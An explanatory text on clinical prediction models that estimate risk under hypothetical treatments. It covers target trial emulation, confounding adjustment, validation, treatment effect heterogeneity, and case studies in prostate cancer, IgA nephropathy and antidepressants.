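Many developers skip the first step. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 prognostic models for Covid-19 published by early May 2020. Twenty-one of the papers (64%) recommended their model for decisions about starting treatment but used methods that could not support such decisions. Twelve of these did not mention treatments that patients received after the forecast, five mentioned them but did not account for them, and four counted treatment as part of the bad outcome.

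Another seven papers (21%) did not make clear which risk they were estimating. In the other five, the method matched the aim, and all five predicted a combined outcome that included treatment. None of the 33 estimated what the risk would be if a treatment were withheld. These papers came from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the figures may be worse than in less rushed fields. But the problem also exists elsewhere. A review from October 2026, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, found that most available models in its field still estimate prognosis under observed care.

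Prosepe and colleagues also showed how much the choice of question matters. They fitted four models to the records of 22,251 Dutch patients hospitalised with Covid-19. The models used the same inputs and differed only in how they handled admission to intensive care. The table gives the models' forecasts for a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions.

| What the model forecasts within 28 days | How it handles intensive care | Forecast |
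|---|---|---|
| Death under current care | Ignores it | 40% |
| Death or admission to intensive care | Counts it as a bad outcome | 46% |
| Death before any admission to intensive care | Counts only deaths that occur without it | 33% |
| Death if nobody were ever admitted to intensive care | Estimates its effect and removes it | 39% |

A hospital rationing intensive care beds would need the forecast in the last row. If intensive care saves lives, that figure should be higher than the risk under current care, but it was slightly lower. The researchers blame confounding, because the dataset lacked important signs of severity such as breathing rate and oxygen saturation.

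### Naming the decision

Luijken and colleagues ask modellers to specify elements such as the treatment options and the time horizon. These are harder to specify for a treatment that continues over time than for a single operation. A decision not to take blood pressure drugs, like "no drug" for the cancer patient, doesn't rule out starting next month. Van Geloven therefore prefers to forecast the five-year cardiovascular risk if the person takes no blood pressure drugs throughout that period.

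Doctors also revisit many treatment decisions. Luijken and colleagues suggest that if doctors will use a model again soon, it may make sense to specify each treatment option for only a short period and predict a short-term outcome. If they use the model once a year, the options need to cover a longer period.

Even a treatment definition that looks precise can differ from what the model estimates. *Predicting time-to-event outcomes under different intervention strategies* (Prosepe, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes a model that compares a preterm baby's risk of major bleeding or death over three days with and without a platelet transfusion. The treatment option was "a transfusion within six hours", but babies in the records often had further transfusions later. The model was therefore estimating the risk with one transfusion now and any later ones that doctors would usually give.

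### Designing the trial one would run

Once the decision is clear, researchers can describe the randomised trial that would answer the question and then imitate it with existing records, a method called target trial emulation. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method's main value is to prevent errors that researchers introduce themselves. In a trial, a patient qualifies, is assigned a treatment and starts follow-up at practically the same moment. Researchers who use existing records must choose these three moments afterwards, and they often choose badly.

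The table shows how Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) set up such a trial in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*. They wanted to predict the cardiovascular risk people would have without statins, and used a study of 6,814 US adults, of whom 4,149 qualified.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People with no history of statin use or cardiovascular disease, and with cholesterol in the range where guidelines consider statins |
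| Treatment strategy | No statins for ten years |
| Start of follow-up | The second examination, so that earlier data can show who already took statins and how healthy people were |
| Outcome | Heart attack, death from coronary heart disease or ischaemic stroke |
| People who depart from the strategy | Their follow-up ends when they start a statin, and similar people who have not started count for more |

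Comparing people who are already taking a treatment with people who are not can hide harm that occurs soon after starting it. An observational study found less coronary heart disease among women already taking hormone therapy than among women who were not. A later randomised trial found more heart disease in women assigned to start hormones. The observational study had missed much of the harm because women who developed heart disease soon after starting were less likely to be among the established users. When other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who were just starting hormones with women who were not, they found an increase in risk similar to the trial's.

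Immortal time can bias the estimate just as much. Suppose researchers compare surgery within six months of a lung cancer diagnosis with no surgery. If they group patients by whether they eventually had surgery, everyone in the surgery group must have survived until the operation, while patients who died waiting for it are counted in the no-surgery group. This makes surgery look better than it is. In one analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, a design with this flaw gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which suggests a large benefit. A design that imitated the relevant trial gave 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

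One solution is to copy each patient's record and put one copy in each group. A copy leaves the analysis when the patient's real treatment stops matching the group's strategy. The "no surgery" copy leaves on the day of an operation, and the "surgery" copy leaves at six months if there has been no operation. A death in the third month before any operation therefore correctly counts in both groups. Because copies do not leave at random, the researchers give extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble those that left.

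Mistakes of this kind are common. Hansford and colleagues report that over 75% of 200 sampled observational drug studies had at least one avoidable design bias. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) gives the share as 70%. TARGET, a 21-item reporting guideline published in 2025, recommends that researchers describe each part of the target trial and how they imitated it.

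*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 pairs of an emulation and the real trial it imitated. The correlation between their effect estimates was 0.58, and in 79% of pairs the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In the 62 pairs whose designs matched most closely, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% met that standard, compared with 68% of the other 44.

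These results are encouraging for questions that records can represent well, but they probably make the method look more reliable than it is. Researchers who imitate a published trial know its result in advance, and two imprecise estimates can easily count as agreeing if the criterion is that chance could explain their difference. Nearly all the pairs concerned drugs. They also compared average effects, whereas a doctor needs the absolute risk for a particular kind of patient.

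### A worked example

Confounding by indication remains even in a well-designed study. Suppose 200 patients have a severe form of a disease and 200 have a mild form. Without treatment, 40% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones would have a bad outcome, and treatment halves both risks. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Bad outcomes | Untreated | Bad outcomes |
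|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 180 | 36 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 180 | 18 (10%) |
| All | 200 | 37 (18.5%) | 200 | 26 (13%) |

If researchers ignore severity, treatment looks harmful, because the risk is 18.5% among treated patients and 13% among untreated patients. But within each row of the table, treatment halves the risk. Since the two forms are equally common, the risk if everyone were treated is the average of 20% and 5%, or 12.5%. The risk if nobody were treated is the average of 40% and 10%, or 25%.

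Whether a model should average over severity depends on what doctors will know when they use it. If they can enter the severity, the model should report 20% against 40% for a severe patient. If severity takes an expensive scan that most clinics lack, the model can report only 12.5% against 25%, but its developers still need severity in their own data to get those figures right. Boyer and colleagues make this point in general form. Let X be what the finished model receives and L the other variables needed to remove confounding. Then

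P(Yᵃ∣X) = Σ P(Y∣X, L=l, A=a) × P(L=l∣X)

where the sum runs over the possible values l of L.

### Three assumptions

This calculation gives the right answer only if three assumptions hold.

Exchangeability means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treated and the untreated would have fared equally well, on average, if they had all received the same treatment. In the example, the 20 untreated severe patients have to represent all 200. If doctors had left those 20 untreated because they looked stronger, and the true untreated risk in the severe group was 60%, the table would look the same. The data therefore cannot confirm exchangeability, and researchers have to defend it using knowledge of how doctors made their decisions.

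Prosepe does this for a model of survival with and without a liver transplant. European transplant centres allocate livers mainly by a score that the registry records, which makes exchangeability more plausible. But the registry omits blood sodium, an important predictor of death, and some of the reasons doctors decline a liver. Prosepe concludes that exchangeability holds reasonably well, though not perfectly.

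Overlap, or positivity, means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors had treated all 200 severe patients, the records would not show what happens to severe patients without treatment. A model could still estimate their untreated risk by extrapolating from the mild patients, but users couldn't tell from the output that it had done so. Overlap is the only one of the three assumptions that researchers can largely check, by counting how many patients of each kind received each option. The check gets harder as the number of characteristics grows, because fewer patients share the same combination. In the transplant data, any patient on the waiting list could in principle receive any liver, but patients in a stable condition almost never received a poor one.

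Consistency means that a treated patient's recorded outcome is the one the named treatment would produce in that patient. It fails when one name covers several treatments. "Lowering blood pressure through lifestyle" might mean diet or exercise, which may have different effects, and "liver transplant" covers donor livers of differing quality. Researchers can look for recorded differences in dose or type, but they cannot detect unrecorded versions of a treatment.

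### Choosing what to adjust for

A model needs to adjust for the variables that influence both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Developers of ordinary models often keep whichever variables improve accuracy, but when estimating the effect of a treatment, this can lead them to adjust for one of its consequences. The model of COVID-19 deaths had this problem with smoking, because it adjusted for lung disease, which smoking can cause. Experts who know how doctors choose the treatment therefore have to help select the variables.

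Estimating risk is also harder when treatment continues over time. A doctor may start a statin because a patient's cholesterol has risen, and the statin then lowers the cholesterol, which affects the next decision. Ignoring the later cholesterol measurements leaves confounding in place, but entering them into the risk model as ordinary inputs removes some of the statin's benefit from the estimate. Researchers can avoid both errors by using these measurements only to calculate how likely each patient was to be treated at each visit.

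### Three ways to adjust

Outcome modelling, also called g-computation, uses the patients who received a treatment to estimate risk from patient characteristics, then applies that estimate to everyone. The averages of 12.5% and 25% in the worked example came from this method. With many characteristics, researchers replace the rows of the table with a regression or a machine learning model, and the accuracy of the forecast then depends on the quality of that model.

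Inverse-probability weighting models the doctors' choices instead. It weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Severe patients had a 90% chance of treatment, so each treated one counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 patients. Mild patients had a 10% chance, so each treated one counts as ten. After weighting, the 36 bad outcomes among treated severe patients become 40, and the one among treated mild patients becomes ten. That makes 50 bad outcomes in a weighted group of 400, or 12.5%. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 100 in 400, or 25%.

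Large weights make the estimate unstable. If two of the 20 treated mild patients had done badly instead of one, the estimate would have risen from 12.5% to 15%.

A doubly robust method combines the two. It starts with the outcome model's forecast for everyone and then uses the weights to correct the model's errors:

estimated risk = average of m(X) + [I(A=a) / e(X)] × [Y − m(X)]

Here X includes all the variables needed for adjustment, m(X) is the outcome model's forecast under treatment a, e(X) is the probability of receiving a, and I(A=a) is 1 for patients who received a and 0 for the rest. Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and forecasts a risk of 18.5% for every treated patient. For the 180 treated severe patients, the forecast is 33.3 bad outcomes, 2.7 fewer than occurred, and dividing by their e(X) of 0.9 gives a correction of +3. For the 20 treated mild patients, the forecast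 is 3.7, which is 2.7 more than occurred, and dividing by their e(X) of 0.1 gives −27. The total correction is −24 in 400 patients, or −6 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 12.5%.

If the outcome model is right and the treatment probabilities are wrong, the errors average out to zero and the answer is again correct. If both are wrong, the answer may be wrong. None of the three methods can adjust for a confounder that is missing from the data.

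### Trial effects or records alone

*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) found 13 papers, published by the end of 2019, with methods for making such predictions. Three added treatment effects from outside sources, such as trials, to a risk model. The other ten estimated both the risks and the treatment effects from records.

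A simple method applies the treatment effect found in trials to a patient's untreated risk. If that risk is 12% and a drug prevents a third of events, the risk with the drug is 8%. The breast cancer tool Predict, which is unrelated to the New Zealand PREDICT equations, works in much this way, with treatment effects fixed at their trial values. Randomisation protects the treatment effect from confounding, but the method assumes that the effect in trial participants also applies to the patients the model is used for. It usually also assumes that the relative effect is the same for everyone.

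The starting risk must be the risk without treatment. In the earlier statin example, people with a 12% untreated risk had a forecast of 9.6% under current care, because 60% of them soon started the drug. Applying the drug's one-third reduction to 9.6% gives a treated risk of 6.4% instead of 8%, and understates the benefit as 3.2 percentage points instead of 4. If developers know what share started treatment and how well it works, they can recover the untreated risk: 9.6% / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4) = 12%.

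Van Geloven warns of a subtler error, applying a trial's overall odds ratio or hazard ratio to groups with different untreated risks. Suppose a drug cuts the odds of death to a quarter of their untreated value in two equally large groups with untreated risks of 80% and 20%. Their risks fall to 50% and about 6%, so the average risk falls from 50% to 28%. The odds in the whole trial therefore fall to only 39% of their untreated value, and a model that used this overall odds ratio for each group would understate the benefit in both.

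Estimating everything from records avoids these problems of fit. Records cover many patients, who resemble those the model will be used for. The analysis can include treatments that no trial has tested and let the effect differ between patients. However, every estimate depends on exchangeability.

Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, used records of 453,451 people in New Zealand to compare three ways of estimating risk under treatment: applying published treatment effects, applying effects estimated from the records by weighting, and the naive method of changing an input to an ordinary model. The three gave similar estimates for giving up smoking, with the median five-year cardiovascular risk among smokers falling from 3.9% to between 2.5% and 2.8%.

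Starting blood pressure drugs lowered the forecast risk only when the forecast used the published effect, a 27% reduction. The other two approaches implied that the drugs raise risk. The researchers call this implausible and say it almost certainly reflects remaining confounding, even though they adjusted for the confounders they could identify. Weighting also made cholesterol-lowering drugs look harmful.

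When good trials of a treatment exist, it is safer to take the treatment effect from them than from patient records, which are most useful for estimating the untreated risk. Trial results can also help keep a model current. In records of 3,236 Covid-19 patients from four Dutch hospitals, Prosepe found that updating a mortality model with trial evidence on new treatments gave better calibration than updating it from new records alone, though it did not improve discrimination. Where no suitable trial exists, records may be the only option. Lin and colleagues recommend trying several methods and reporting the full range of results.

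### Checking the forecasts

Ordinary validation compares each patient's predicted risk with what happened to them. This doesn't work for predictions of untreated risk in patients who were treated, because nobody observes what would have happened to them without treatment. In the worked example, a perfect model of untreated risk gives 40% to severe patients and 10% to mild ones.

| Patients used for validation | Average forecast | Observed risk | AUC |
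|---|---|---|---|
| All 400, whatever treatment they received | 25% | 15.8% | 0.62 |
| The 200 untreated patients | 13% | 13% | 0.62 |
| The 200 untreated patients, weighted | 25% | 25% | 0.70 |

Among all 400 patients, treatment again makes a correct forecast look too high. Checking only untreated patients corrects the measured calibration here but not the AUC, because few severe patients remain. A model that does not receive severity and correctly forecasts 25% for everyone would look miscalibrated in this check, because only 13% of the untreated patients had a bad outcome. Weighting the untreated patients to represent all 400 gives the correct result for both models.

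Validating models the wrong way can also lead developers to choose the wrong one. Boyer and colleagues simulated patients, about half of whom received a treatment, and compared two models meant to predict outcomes without it, one that ignored treatment and one that used weighting to account for it. When compared with the observed outcomes, the model that ignored treatment had the smaller mean squared error, 2.9 versus 5.5. But when compared with the outcomes patients would have had without treatment, which are known in a simulation, the weighted model did better, with an error of 1.0 versus 3.6. Validation with weights recovered these true errors.

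The ranking also reversed in their statin data. Under ordinary validation, a standard model had a slightly lower error than a model designed to predict risk without statins (0.069 against 0.072). Under a doubly robust estimate, the standard model's error was slightly higher (0.090 against 0.087). Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Three estimates of the error of the model for risk without statins should have agreed but ranged from 0.085 to 0.099, a sign that at least one of the models used to compute them was wrong.

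A similar problem arises when developers want the difference between two forecasts. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, show that the model with the most accurate forecasts can give the worst estimate of the treatment effect, because its errors may differ between treated and untreated patients. In simulations and three health datasets, choosing models by ordinary mean squared error worked worst. The best measure on average was the R-risk, the mean of

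[(Y − m(X)) − (A − e(X)) × τ(X)]²

where m(X) is now the expected outcome under current care and e(X) the probability of treatment. In the worked example, severe patients have a risk of 22% under current care, and those who go untreated differ from the expected treatment by 0 − 0.9. With the true effect of −20 percentage points, the formula expects their risk to be 18 points above average, or 40%, which is what the records show. A wrong effect would leave a larger error.

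*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) extends calibration, the C-index and other performance measures to outcomes that take years to appear. It ends each patient's follow-up when their treatment departs from the strategy in question, then weights the patients who remain. The treatment probabilities used in the weights have to come from the validation data, because doctors there may choose treatments differently from doctors in the development data. None of the 13 papers in the 2021 review had assessed performance under the treatment in question.

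Keogh and van Geloven applied their method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver. Their models estimated the average risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant within three years at 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both averages were close to the weighted observed risks. The C-index was 0.75 for the forecasts without a transplant but only 0.56 for those with one. The models could therefore identify who was in most danger while waiting, but could hardly predict who would do well after the operation.

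This kind of validation relies on the same assumptions as the model. If a confounder is missing from the records, it can distort the forecasts and the check in the same direction, so a wrong model can pass. In simulations that broke the assumptions, the weighted measures were biased, though in 58 of 64 comparisons they were less biased than a check restricted to patients who had followed the strategy. A randomised trial can check the forecasts of risk without treatment and does not depend on exchangeability, because the outcomes in its untreated arm show directly whether those forecasts were right for the kind of patient it enrolled.

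## Finding out which patients benefit more from a treatment

A drug that works on average in a trial may not be worthwhile for every patient who qualified, because its effect can vary with patients' characteristics. Researchers call this variation effect heterogeneity, and it can arise in two ways.

If a treatment prevents the same fraction of bad outcomes in everyone, people at higher risk gain more, as with the anticoagulant drugs discussed earlier. For instance, a drug that prevents 25% of heart attacks prevents one per 100 people at a 4% risk and ten per 100 at a 40% risk. Researchers call this pattern risk magnification.

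The relative effect may also vary from patient to patient. For example, clot-dissolving drugs for stroke work better the sooner patients get them. Researchers can't learn this from a patient's baseline risk, so they have to study how the treatment effect changes with the delay before treatment.

Whether a treatment's effect varies between patients depends on the scale used to measure it. A treatment that lowers risk from 40% to 35% in one group and from 10% to 5% in another has the same absolute effect in both, but the relative reduction is 12.5% in the first group and 50% in the second. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, judge clinical importance on the absolute scale and consider variation important when it is large enough that some patients should have the treatment and others should not. Oncologists usually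 test predictive markers on the relative scale, because almost any prognostic marker would count as predictive on the absolute scale.

### Risk modelling

The PATH statement, guidance on analysing randomised trials from a panel of 16 experts, distinguishes risk modelling from effect modelling. In risk modelling, analysts use a prognostic model, preferably one that others have validated, to calculate each participant's risk at the start of the trial. They then divide participants into groups by risk, often quarters, and compare the treatment arms within each group.

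In RITA-3, a trial of invasive treatment for acute coronary syndrome (heart attack and unstable angina), bad outcomes were about eight times as common in the highest-risk eighth of patients as in the lowest-risk quarter. The benefits outweighed the harms in the highest-risk patients, but low-risk patients did not benefit.

If no suitable risk model exists, analysts can build one from the trial, but they should use data from both arms. A model built only on the control arm partly fits those patients' chance outcomes. Its high-risk group then includes too many controls who happened to do badly, and its low-risk group includes too many who happened to do well. Treated patients are not sorted by their own chance outcomes in this way, so the treatment looks better than it is for high-risk patients and worse than it is for low-risk patients.

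*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and used models to predict how treatment effects differed between patients in 162 trials. One of these trials tested apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in people with cancer. Apixaban halved the rate of clots overall, but the two thirds of participants with a predicted risk below 8% had no benefit and more bleeding.

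Benefit does not always rise with risk. Heparin, another drug against clots, made no overall difference in patients hospitalised with COVID-19, but the 60% at lowest risk seemed to benefit and the 30% at highest risk seemed to be harmed. In heart failure, implanted defibrillators mainly saved the lives of patients at intermediate risk. A doctor who assumed the same relative effect in every patient would have given both treatments to the patients at highest risk first. Selby and colleagues suggest that some patients at very high risk have irreversible disease, or are likely to have the outcome for reasons the treatment does not address.

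Researchers can also apply the approach to ordinary records if they adjust for confounding. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compares two types of blood pressure drug in this way. For patients at low risk of a heart attack, the choice between them made a negligible absolute difference to the three outcomes the drugs are meant to prevent.

### Effect modelling

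Effect modelling estimates directly how the treatment effect depends on patients' characteristics. The simplest version is a regression with an interaction term:

log odds of the outcome = b₀ + b₁A + b₂X + b₃(A × X)

Here A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and X is a characteristic such as age. The coefficient b₂ describes how age affects the risk in untreated patients, and b₃ describes how age changes the effect of treatment. If b₃ is zero, the treatment has the same odds ratio at every age. With machine learning methods, researchers can include many characteristics without specifying the interactions in advance.

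Meta-learners estimate treatment effects using ordinary prediction models. The T-learner trains one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtracts one prediction from the other. Treatment effects are usually much smaller than the risks being predicted, so errors matter more. If each prediction is typically off by five percentage points and the errors are unrelated, the difference is typically off by about seven, which could hide a true effect of five. The S-learner trains a single model with treatment as an input and runs it twice for each patient, once with treatment and once without. It tends instead to underestimate effects, because a model with many inputs may hardly use the treatment and predict almost no effect for anyone.

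The X-learner adds a step to the T-learner. It uses the model of untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to each treated patient without treatment. If a treated patient did not relapse and the model predicts a 30% risk for her, her provisional effect is 0 − 30, or −30 percentage points. The X-learner does the reverse for untreated patients. It then trains two new models to predict these provisional effects from patients' characteristics and takes a weighted average of their predictions. This helps when one group is much larger than the other, because a model trained on the larger group can estimate the smaller group's missing outcomes well.

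A causal forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree splits patients into branches whose treatment effects differ, whereas an ordinary decision tree makes the outcomes differ as much as possible. Typically, each tree uses some patients to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects, because using the same patients for both would exaggerate the differences. To estimate the effect for a new patient, the forest compares treated and untreated past patients, giving more weight to those who more often end up in the same final branch as she does.

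Other methods, which *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* calls optimal treatment regime methods, focus on separating patients who benefit from those who do not. They may not show how large the benefit is, which a patient worried about side effects would want to know.

### Why differences in effect are hard to find

Most trials are large enough to detect an average effect, but much too small to show how it varies. Suppose a trial has N patients, half of them treated, and the outcome has variance σ² in each arm. The average effect is a difference between two means, each based on N/2 patients, so its variance is

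2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

If the trial has two equal subgroups, the estimated effect in each comes from half the patients and has a variance of 8σ²/N. The difference between the two estimates has a variance of 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

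The table applies this to a trial of 1,000 patients with an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of ten percentage points.

| What researchers want to detect | Benefit in the two subgroups | Patients needed for 80% power | Power with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average effect | 10 points on average | 1,000 | 80% |
| A difference as large as the average effect | 15 and 5 points | 4,000 | 29% |
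| A difference half as large | 12.5 and 7.5 points | 16,000 | 11% |

With 1,000 patients, the estimated difference must reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. A true difference of five points can reach that threshold only if chance nearly triples the estimate, so significant differences in small trials are usually exaggerated.

Testing many characteristics makes false positives more likely. The effect models that Selby and colleagues reviewed tested a median of 17 characteristics. If none of the 17 changed the treatment effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or 58%.

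Published analyses of the same trial data have contradicted each other. Two groups applied causal forests to data from the same two trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, and only one found that the effect varied between patients. In a trial comparing two drugs that prevent strokes, one report found three characteristics that seemed to change the effect, while another used four machine learning methods and found none. In one report, the evidence changed when researchers reran the same algorithm with a different random starting point.

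### Which approach to choose

Kent and colleagues recommend risk modelling when a trial has shown an overall effect, participants' risks vary widely and the treatment has appreciable harms or burdens. They limit their recommendations on effect modelling to characteristics with strong prior evidence, such as the time from a stroke to clot-dissolving treatment. A companion paper, *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement: explanation and elaboration* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020), advises against picking characteristics by testing them one at a time and recommends methods that shrink the estimated interactions towards zero to counter exaggeration.

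Both papers urge caution when a trial shows no overall effect. An earlier study applied risk modelling to 18 such trials and found no clinically useful result in any of them. An exception is a treatment that can both cause and prevent the outcome. For example, clot-dissolving drugs can prevent disability after a stroke by restoring blood flow, but they can also cause it through bleeding. A trial may therefore show no average effect even though some patients benefit and others are harmed.

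Selby and colleagues judged that 20 of 23 claims of heterogeneity from risk models were credible (87%), compared with 10 of 31 from effect models (32%). Nine of those ten effect models had predicted benefit correctly in patients from outside the development data. As the reviewers acknowledge, the scoring favours risk models, because a single risk score with planned cut-offs easily meets the criteria that guard against searching through many variables. The review also covered only papers that cited the PATH statement, and Kent, who led the statement, was one of the four reviewers. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often either approach is right, but the importance of external validation is hard to dispute.

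Effect modelling can reveal differences in benefit that risk modelling misses. Seven reports used both methods, and the effect model added new information in one, which studied corticosteroids (anti-inflammatory drugs) for pneumonia. The risk model predicted almost no benefit for 36% of patients because their risk was low. In the effect model, benefit depended mainly on C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that the risk model did not include. The effect model predicted no benefit for patients with lower levels, who made up nearly half of the total, and it did better in external validation.

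### Checking predicted benefit

Doutreligne and Varoquaux found that the model that best predicts outcomes can be the worst at estimating treatment effects. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* (Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 simulated patients. One model explained 33% of the variation in outcomes and another explained 26%. But the first model left out an important interaction with treatment, so it explained only 32% of the variation in true benefit, compared with 95% for the second.

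Nobody knows a real patient's true benefit, so researchers check predictions in groups. They group a trial's participants by predicted benefit and compare treated and control patients within each group. Calibration for benefit is the agreement between predicted and actual treatment effects. Suppose a model predicts an average benefit of ten percentage points for a group of 1,000. If 140 of the 500 control patients have a bad outcome (28%) and 100 of the 500 treated patients do (20%), the observed benefit is eight points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about three to 13 points, so even with a group this large, researchers cannot tell whether the prediction is accurate or twice the true benefit.

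The c-for-benefit measures how well a model ranks patients by treatment benefit, a property called discrimination. Researchers match each treated patient with a control patient who has a similar predicted benefit. A pair scores +1 if only the control patient had the bad outcome, −1 if only the treated patient did, and 0 if their outcomes were the same. The c-for-benefit is the probability that, of two pairs with different scores, the one with the higher score had the higher predicted benefit.

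Even a perfect model can have a low c-for-benefit. Suppose every patient has a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment halves that risk for half of them and does nothing for the rest. A model that correctly identified every patient who benefits would score only about 0.56, counting ties in predicted benefit as half, because each matched pair's outcomes depend so much on chance. Efthimiou and colleagues add that it is unclear what the measure estimates, and that different ways of matching patients can give different results.

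They also propose measuring decision accuracy, which is how well a model identifies patients whose benefit exceeds the level that makes treatment worthwhile. A model can overstate large benefits and still lead to good decisions if it is accurate near that level.

### Hormone therapy for prostate cancer

Men who have radiotherapy for prostate cancer often also take drugs that suppress testosterone, which can cause hot flushes, bone loss and sexual problems. Artera's software, ArteraAI Prostate, analyses digital images of biopsy tissue together with clinical data such as age and PSA. It began as a prognostic model. Using data on 5,654 men from five randomised trials, Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* that the model forecast metastasis and death better than standard risk groups did. The study did not show who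 benefits from which therapy, despite its title.

In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt and colleagues (2023) trained a model on four trials to predict which men would benefit from hormone therapy. They tested it on a fifth trial, in which 1,594 men had been randomly assigned to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy. The model classed 543 men (34%) as likely to benefit. Among them, hormone therapy reduced the rate of distant metastasis by about two thirds (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). Among the other 1,051, the hazard ratio was 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43). A formal test suggested that the effect of hormone therapy differed between the men classed as likely to benefit and the rest (P = 0.01).

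This is the kind of evidence a predictive marker needs, because the comparison was randomised and the model was not trained on data from that trial. But it is only one trial, and the confidence interval for the men classed as unlikely to benefit still includes a 41% reduction in metastasis. The trial also recruited in the 1990s and early 2000s, when radiation doses were lower, so the added benefit of hormone therapy may be different with modern radiotherapy.

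The FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate in 2025 as prognostic software that estimates the long-term risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The authorisation therefore does not establish which men benefit from hormone therapy.

A later analysis used the software in STAMPEDE, a trial that included men with high-risk cancer that had not spread. Some received abiraterone, a stronger hormone drug, in addition to standard care. In the quarter of men with a positive result, abiraterone lowered the five-year risk of death from prostate cancer from 17% to 9%. In the others, it lowered the risk from 7% to 4%. The absolute benefit was eight percentage points in the first group and three in the second, but the relative reductions were almost the same, at 47% and 43%. For this outcome, the larger absolute benefit seems to come mostly from higher baseline risk. That may still be a good reason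 to give the first group abiraterone, but a good prognostic model could have identified these men too.

### Corticosteroids for IgA nephropathy

IgA nephropathy is a kidney disease in which an antibody builds up in the kidney's filters. Corticosteroids may slow it, but trials have given conflicting results and the side effects can be life-threatening. In *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used existing records of 1,022 patients to try to identify who benefits. They applied an X-learner to clinical data, pathologists' scores and measurements that a deep learning system made from biopsy images. The outcome was kidney failure or the loss of at least half of kidney function within five years.

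The researchers developed the model on 464 patients and tested it on 558 others. Corticosteroids had no clear benefit overall. Patients with a high predicted benefit gained 0.43 years without progression (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.73), or about five months. Those with a low predicted benefit gained nothing (−0.005 years, −0.3 to 0.22). By a rough calculation from these intervals, the groups differ by 0.1 to 0.8 years, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Hölscher and colleagues estimate that following the model would reduce corticosteroid use by 60.7%.

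However, doctors chose who got corticosteroids, and their reasons may have differed between the two groups. The study counted patients as treated if they started corticosteroids within a year of their biopsy, although follow-up began at the biopsy. It also excluded patients who started later. Both choices can introduce the immortal time bias described earlier, unless the analysis corrects for it. The validation was not fully independent, because one large European study supplied patients to both the development and the validation data. The model linked benefit to inflammation between the kidney's tubules and in their walls, which is plausible for a drug that suppresses inflammation. A randomised trial with stored biopsies could test the model without confounding by indication. Doctors should probably wait for that trial before withholding corticosteroids because of a low score.

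### Do people really differ in their response to antidepressants?

Sceptics doubt that the effects of treatments for depression vary much between patients. Some patients improve greatly on an antidepressant and others do not, but depression also fluctuates and often improves without treatment. A patient's improvement on a drug is therefore not the same as the drug's effect on that patient.

Response rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose patients start with a score of 24 on a depression scale, and researchers count a fall of at least 12 points as a response. On placebo, scores fall by nine points on average, with a standard deviation of eight, so about 35% of patients respond if the falls follow a normal distribution. If the drug lowers every patient's score by exactly three more points, 50% respond. A reader could wrongly conclude that the drug works for an extra 15% of patients and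 fails in the rest, although everyone gained the same amount.

One way to look for real variation is to compare the spread of outcomes on drug and placebo. If Y⁰ is a patient's final score on placebo and τ is the effect of the drug, the variance of scores on the drug is

Var(Y⁰ + τ) = Var(Y⁰) + Var(τ) + 2Cov(Y⁰, τ)

If the effect varies independently of the placebo score, the last term is zero and scores should vary more on the drug than on placebo. With a standard deviation of eight on placebo and four for the effect, the standard deviation on the drug would be √(64 + 16), or 8.9, which is 12% higher than on placebo. *What are the chances for personalised treatment with antidepressants?* (Plöderl and Hengartner, 2019) and *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) combined many placebo-controlled trials and found almost the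 same spread in both arms. This suggests the average effect may be a reasonable estimate for most patients.

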